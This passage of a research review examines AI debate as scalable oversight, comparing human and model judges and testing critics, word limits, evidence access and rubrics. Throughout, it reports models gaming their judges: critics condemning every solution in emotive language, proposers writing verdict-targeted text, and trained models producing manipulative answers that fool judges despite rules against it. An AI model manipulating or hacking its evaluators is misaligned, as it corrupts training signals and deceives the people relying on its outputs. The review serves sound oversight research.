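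Confidence makes people harder to correct. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, people who started with a wrong answer corrected it 62% of the time if their confidence was low, but only 33% of the time if it was high. Carro and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction, though it wasn't significant.

After a debate, a person's confidence gives some indication of whether they are right. In Carro and colleagues' data, about 61% of human verdicts were right overall, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of 75 or more. Confidence was a worse guide for models with an assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence depended much more on whether its answer fitted the assigned belief than on whether the answer was correct. Gemma reported confidence above 93 in every condition, even when its accuracy fell sharply. Weighting votes by confidence may therefore work for people but not for models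 that share a false belief.

Human confidence is much less useful after a consultancy than after a debate. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone states and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so people would have done better after consultancies by doing that.

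In the same study, people were more likely to switch answers when the consultant was right, but a wrong consultant still often persuaded them. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions when the consultant was right, while judges who began with the right answer switched in 51% of sessions when the consultant was wrong.

### Checking an answer one already trusts

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether human judges do better when they can look things up. Each of 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. One group also received the model's suggestions on what to check.

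GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so their research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right.

Their explanations suggest why. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This argument from ignorance is weak because a layperson searching for 20 minutes could easily miss a flaw in an answer about surgery. Experts judged that only 39% of the model's suggested checks were likely to help a non-expert find its mistakes.

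The experiment is about checking one AI's answer, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. A smaller preliminary study came closer to debate. Its 192 participants could chat with an older model that was right 75% of the time, and half of them also read a short argument for each possible answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Reading both sides may have helped a little, but neither side had to answer the other. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several turns.

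Human attention is also limited. For this reason, Carro and colleagues held their debaters to 100 words per turn, and they excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Their human results therefore describe people who were paying attention. A developer buying thousands of verdicts can't take that for granted. Feng and colleagues' graduates took 7 minutes on average to compare two answers of clearly different quality, and 10 minutes when the answers were similar. A model can read far more in that time, though the order effects show that it doesn't always use what it reads.

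### Judging research proposals

Models have an advantage on questions about COVID-19 or fusion, because the answers were probably in their training data. They seem to lose that advantage when judging which of two new ideas is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking them to pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, 60% is just under two standard errors above chance.

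Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, they scored near chance or below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Nobody argued for either proposal in this test, so debate might still help. But a developer who wants AI judges to reward good research can't assume that a model with an excellent score on factual questions will do so.

### The differences and the evidence for them

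The models in these experiments date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the findings about models will probably go out of date sooner than those about people.

| | People | Models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debates on factual claims | 58% to 70% | 79% to 96% for commercial models in one study, 70% to 79% in the other | Fairly strong, but the models may have known the answers |
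| Change in accuracy with debate | Up by 7 to 16 points | Up by 10 points to down by 25, for models judging alone | Strong that people gain; weak as a comparison, because the starting points differ |
| Wrong answers corrected | About a third | 18% to 63% for commercial models | Weak: the models made few errors |
| Effect of the order of arguments | Not measured within one person | Changed 11% to 58% of legal verdicts | Strong for models; no fair comparison with people |
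| Better content or better writing | Two law graduates rarely agreed on which argument was stronger | Content helps, by an uncertain amount | Weak |
| Confidence as a sign of being right | Useful after debate, misleading after consultancy | Followed the assigned belief more than the truth | Moderate for people; for models, mostly from assigned beliefs |
| Discussion among judges | No gain in accuracy | No gain or some harm with copies of one model, some gain with mixed panels | Preliminary |
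| Choosing between research proposals | About 77% agreement with experts | 60% at best | Weak: 92 pairs and no debate |

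## Ways to make a judge weigh reasons

Researchers have tried to make judges respond to reasons by having them check claims, restricting what debaters can write, giving judges access to evidence, and changing judges' instructions or training. Nearly all of these experiments used AI models as judges, on questions with known answers.

### Checking claims instead of accepting testimony

Suppose a critic says that a program crashes when given an empty list. The judge can work through the program with that input, or it can just note that the critic disagrees with the programmer. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped judges that worked through such claims but not judges that mostly summarised them.

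The researchers had debaters work on 976 programming problems or 120 abstract logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy read it and decided whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and neither debater had an assigned position. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, in which the proposer explained its solution without a critic.

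The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
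| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself when its verdict was correct. Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, though the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the last two pairings, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero, and the judges checked much less when they had a critic.

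Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which missing condition was to blame. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

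They did test what happens when the critic's advantage shrinks, by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that the debaters used. The judge's score with consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score with debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate added only 3.3 points for the stronger judge, but the weaker judge with a critic still did better than the stronger judge without one.

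It is less clear that the successful judges were weighing the critic's reasons, since a judge can write out its own derivation and still adopt the critic's conclusion. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The critic presumably makes its mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. Still, the researchers concede that much of the judges' behaviour is probably "rubber stamping".

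The follow-up added mathematics problems, which brought the number of combinations to eight, and debate beat consultancy in five of them. In one of the five, debate came out ahead only because the consultant's explanations made the judge worse. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 overstates the benefit of debate because it favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy, which had also risen in all five combinations, so the benefit is real but smaller than the headline figures. Accuracy rose by about 11 points in both logic pairings, 7.6 on code, and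 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.

In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, so a developer could get nearly all of the benefit from a single critique, at a lower cost. This result does not show that replies never matter.

 

The critic in this experiment had read the solution before writing its first statement, so that statement was already a reply. The critic could also agree with the solution, and most of its mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions, so there were few false objections to rebut. In the fusion debate, the neutron counts came up only because the opponent had made a false claim that needed an answer.

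A critic can also save the judge work by choosing what to check. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, describes a training method in which a critic picks the requirement an answer is most likely to fail, and an outside check determines whether the answer fails it. On eight-sentence biographies, the method scored 0.889 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.867 for an earlier method, and used 5.7 times fewer checks. It needs a reliable way to check the point the critic picks, which a debate judge often lacks.

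### Limits on debaters

Training debaters tests a judge harder, because they can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment in which Alice solves mathematics problems and Bob critiques her solutions. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. It reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded Alice for matching the correct answers instead of for winning the judge's approval, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

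Two points is a small gain, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak instead of declining. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

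The critic also changed how Alice wrote. Without a critic, she increasingly wrote text meant to influence the verdict rather than improve the mathematics, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Late in debate training, she no longer wrote such text, though she still took shortcuts.

These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, because the judge favoured length. Bob could reason privately for as long as he liked. Even with a 150-word limit, he became more forceful and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. One drawback of the word limit is that a critic with 50 words can say which step fails but may not have room to explain a subtle error.

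Asking Bob to be honest didn't work. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward still rose whenever the judge rejected Alice, and he learned to attack just as he did when told to find fault. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she also learned to ignore the instruction and solved the problems instead, because that was the easier way to win.

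In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They don't mind if he lies, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. This is reasonable when the verdict is a training signal, but it would work poorly for someone reading the debate as advice, since Bob's lies could mislead them.

#### When an extra round helps

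Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This judge could no longer solve most problems itself, and false criticisms easily swayed it. Letting Alice reply made its verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from the extra turn. A reply therefore seems to matter most when the judge can't check the critic's claim and the critic has learned to win.

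Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) adds evidence from a cheaper substitute for training, though the debaters' statements still cost about $500 per question. The researchers generated many solutions to each of 28 questions and selected the ones the judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a reply from the proposer as well helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

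The two groups disagree about whether the critic needs training. Selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, so an untrained critic was good enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. The amount of optimization pressure could explain this, since a long training run gives a proposer far more opportunity to find a fixed critic's blind spots than picking the best of ten or twenty solutions does.

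#### Formats that failed

Several other restrictions didn't work. Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions and pick the better one, hoping that a correct solution would help it recognize a wrong one. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution. They also made her write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, but her accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly. Allowing draws didn't help either.

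Another difficulty is that the judge ruled on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. Her answer could be right even if the judge found a flawed step, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. This loses much of the advantage that debate has in theory, where one bad step is enough to decide the verdict.

#### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, got a less encouraging result from a similar design. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposals' accuracy improved more than it did with consultancy. But after about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts got much worse, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had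 learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake.

The proposals kept improving because the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average, even though the judge rejects most of them. A debate can therefore provide a usable training signal even when its verdicts are too unreliable to use as advice.

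Wells and colleagues blame the critic's incentives and the fact that it had the last word. The critic gained by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong and lost nothing by being dishonest. These two factors can't be the whole explanation, because Bob had both in the main Google DeepMind experiment. The weaker judge probably contributed, and the looser length limit of 768 tokens (several hundred words) may have too. When the researchers used Qwen3-30B as the judge too, the same problem developed more slowly.

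They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They haven't established whether these changes would work or just lead to subtler exploits. Their results come from single training runs, which cost an estimated $250 each, and they warn against reading much into the comparison with consultancy.

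### Access to evidence

Judges can resist a confident falsehood more easily if they can see the evidence. In the experiments with hidden stories, a program confirmed that debaters' quotations appeared in the text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the same safeguard while training debaters. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters got better at winning, but training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

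One of their debates shows the limits of verified quotations. The question is why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets and quotes a character's plan to have many children. The other says they are travelling to make money and quotes the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, but neither states why the family is travelling, and the debaters spend their remaining turns arguing about what the quotations mean.

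In a small experiment from 2026, letting the judge ask factual questions made its verdicts worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about fictional worlds. The debaters had a page-long description of the world that the judge couldn't see, but the judge could ask another model whether the description supported a particular claim.

| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
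|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each percentage comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. The larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to 28 with a single question. Some of the smaller judge's changes could be due to chance.

Most of the larger judge's new errors came from misleading answers. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention any dispute, and the answer was "no". The judge then held this against the honest debater. A better checking procedure might prevent such errors.

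Better answers wouldn't have prevented most of the smaller judge's mistakes. In these cases, it asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the stronger case. A "yes" confirms that a claim is true, but the judge must also check whether the claim supports the debater's answer. Because the judge can ask only a few questions, choosing what to ask is part of weighing the reasons.

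### Instructions, rubrics and training

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to be careful, but the same instruction can help one model and harm another. Elasky and colleagues originally told their judges to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a solution only if they could name an input on which it fails, and accept it when in doubt. They then noticed that the Qwen judge sometimes rejected solutions that both debaters had endorsed, based on counterexamples it had invented and often miscalculated.

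Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score by about 8 points with consultancy and made little difference with debate. The same change lowered the gpt-oss-20B judge's score with debate by 5.5 points, partly because the judge gave more verdicts in a format the software couldn't read. A developer would have to test each instruction on the judge they plan to use.

A more specific method is to give the judge a rubric. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and measured how closely smaller judges agreed with it. Rubrics written by the large model raised the agreement (alpha) of an untrained Qwen3-14B judge from 0.42 to 0.61. After training on the large model's scores, that judge's agreement was 0.88 without rubrics and 0.90 with them.

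The researchers then trained other models to get high scores from these judges. Despite the rubrics, the models learned to get nearly perfect scores from the judges while the large model rated their answers worse and worse. A judge can therefore score ordinary answers very accurately and still be easy to exploit, because training produces answers unlike those in the test.

Liu and colleagues seemed to have more success with judges trained to reason before giving a score. Agreement with the large model rose from 0.80 with about 43 tokens of reasoning to 0.89 with about 980. Models trained against the best of these judges also earned high scores from the large model. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one model had learned to write manipulative text instead of doing what the user asked, and that this text fooled the large model too. Adding rules against the trick to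 the large model's instructions didn't stop it.

The trick even worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where this small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. The researchers used as many machines to run the judge as to train the model. These judges had no critic to point out the manipulation. Kenton and colleagues' results give some reason to think a critic would have helped, though those results come from mathematics, where manipulation is easier to distinguish from a good answer.

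A developer can also train a judge on human verdicts. In Arnesen and colleagues' sessions, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time before training, although the consultant was right only half the time. After they trained it on the verdicts people had given in the earlier hidden-story experiments, it became more accurate and stated more realistic probabilities. A judge trained this way may also learn the mistakes people tend to make.

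Better judges may be necessary even if critics improve. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind.

### Having the debaters resolve their disagreement

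*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shifts most of the weighing from the judge to the debaters. Two strong models answer an expert-level multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, identifies the point their disagreement depends on, and keeps its answer or adopts the other one. This continues until they agree or have taken five turns. The judge, a much weaker model, then reads the discussion and decides.

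The researchers tested this on 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer:

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two arguments written separately | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

With weak judges, cooperation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets. Debate also did worse than two arguments without any interaction, so having the models attack each other seems to have confused the judges. With stronger judges the advantage reversed, and debate did about 3 points better.

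The judge, however, contributed very little to the cooperative result. The two models nearly always came to agree, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so accuracy depended on which model gave way. In both pairs, one model had started with the right answer more often than the other. A judge who always picked that model would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the judge scored with the discussion, though a judge wouldn't necessarily know which model that was.

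When the models agree on a wrong answer, the judge has no dissenting argument to alert it. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Their method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the answer, and they haven't tested it in training. It could help people get advice from trustworthy models, but it gives little protection against models that have learned to seek approval.

### Methods for people and methods for models

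Verified quotations and short statements are the best supported methods for human judges, who did well with both in the hidden-story experiments. A critic who points to one mistake should also suit them, because they would have less to read. But the evidence that one critique is enough comes from model judges, and people who can't check the critique may need to hear the reply. Letting people ask a few factual questions is risky for the same reason as with models, unless someone helps them choose questions that matter.

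Model judges allow methods that would be impractical with people. A developer can run thousands of trial verdicts to test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the claims it is given, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. The developer can also retrain the judge or compare different instructions on the same debates. Word limits are more important for model judges in training, where debaters have time to discover any preference the judge has for length. Rubrics and longer reasoning are worth having but shouldn't be the only defence.

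Scoring human judges can achieve some of what training achieves for models. Michael and colleagues rewarded judges for stating accurate probabilities, which discourages unjustified confidence. Panels of judges can complement any of these methods if their members make different mistakes.

### Judging a short debate with a ledger

The experiments suggest tracking three things about each statement: whether it is new to the judge, whether it would matter if true, and whether anyone has checked it. The ledger below illustrates how a judge might do this, but nobody has tested it as a method.

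Ruth and Omar are debating whether a town's museum had more visitors in 2023 than in 2022. Ruth, who has to argue that it did, cites the annual report, which gives 48,000 visitors for 2023 and 41,000 for 2022. Omar replies that a guard he knows spent whole afternoons alone in the galleries. Ruth adds that the local newspaper also printed the 48,000 figure, and that the museum won an award that year.

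Omar then cites a footnote in the report to point out that, since January 2023, the museum has also counted people who only visit its café. He adds that ticket sales, which this change doesn't affect, fell from 36,000 to 33,000. In the last turn, Ruth says that free school visits, which don't require tickets, rose from 5,000 to 10,000.

The judge has the report and the newspaper article, and starts undecided. The probabilities in the last column are rough guesses, loosely based on the odds rule.

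| Statement | New to the judge? | Would it matter if true? | Checked? | Chance that Ruth is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals in the report | Yes | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| The guard's afternoons | Yes | Slightly | No | 85% |
| The newspaper's figure | No, it cites the report | No | Yes | 85% |
| The award | Yes | Hardly | Yes | 85% |
| The change in counting | Yes | Yes, it undermines the totals | Yes | 50% |
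| Ticket sales | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| School visits | Yes | Yes, it could reverse the verdict | No | 20% |

A judge who looked for examples would have given the guard's story too much credit. One who counted confirmed statements would have favoured Ruth by three to two, because the newspaper article and the award are both real. The judge also can't just add up the entries, because the footnote about the café removes most of the value of the totals the judge had already accepted.

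The middle question is the hardest to answer. Before Omar mentioned the footnote, a judge might not have realised that the totals could include people who never saw an exhibit. Filling in the ledger also takes time, and debaters trained against a judge who used it could learn to make statements that only look new and important. The ledger works best as a guide to what the judge should check next.

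Here that is clearly the claim about school visits. It is new and could decide the question, but Omar had no turn left to answer it, so the judge can't infer anything from his silence. If the museum's booking records confirm the 10,000 school visits, the galleries had 43,000 visitors in 2023, up from 41,000 the year before, and Ruth is right. If school visits stayed at 5,000, the total was 38,000 and Omar is right.
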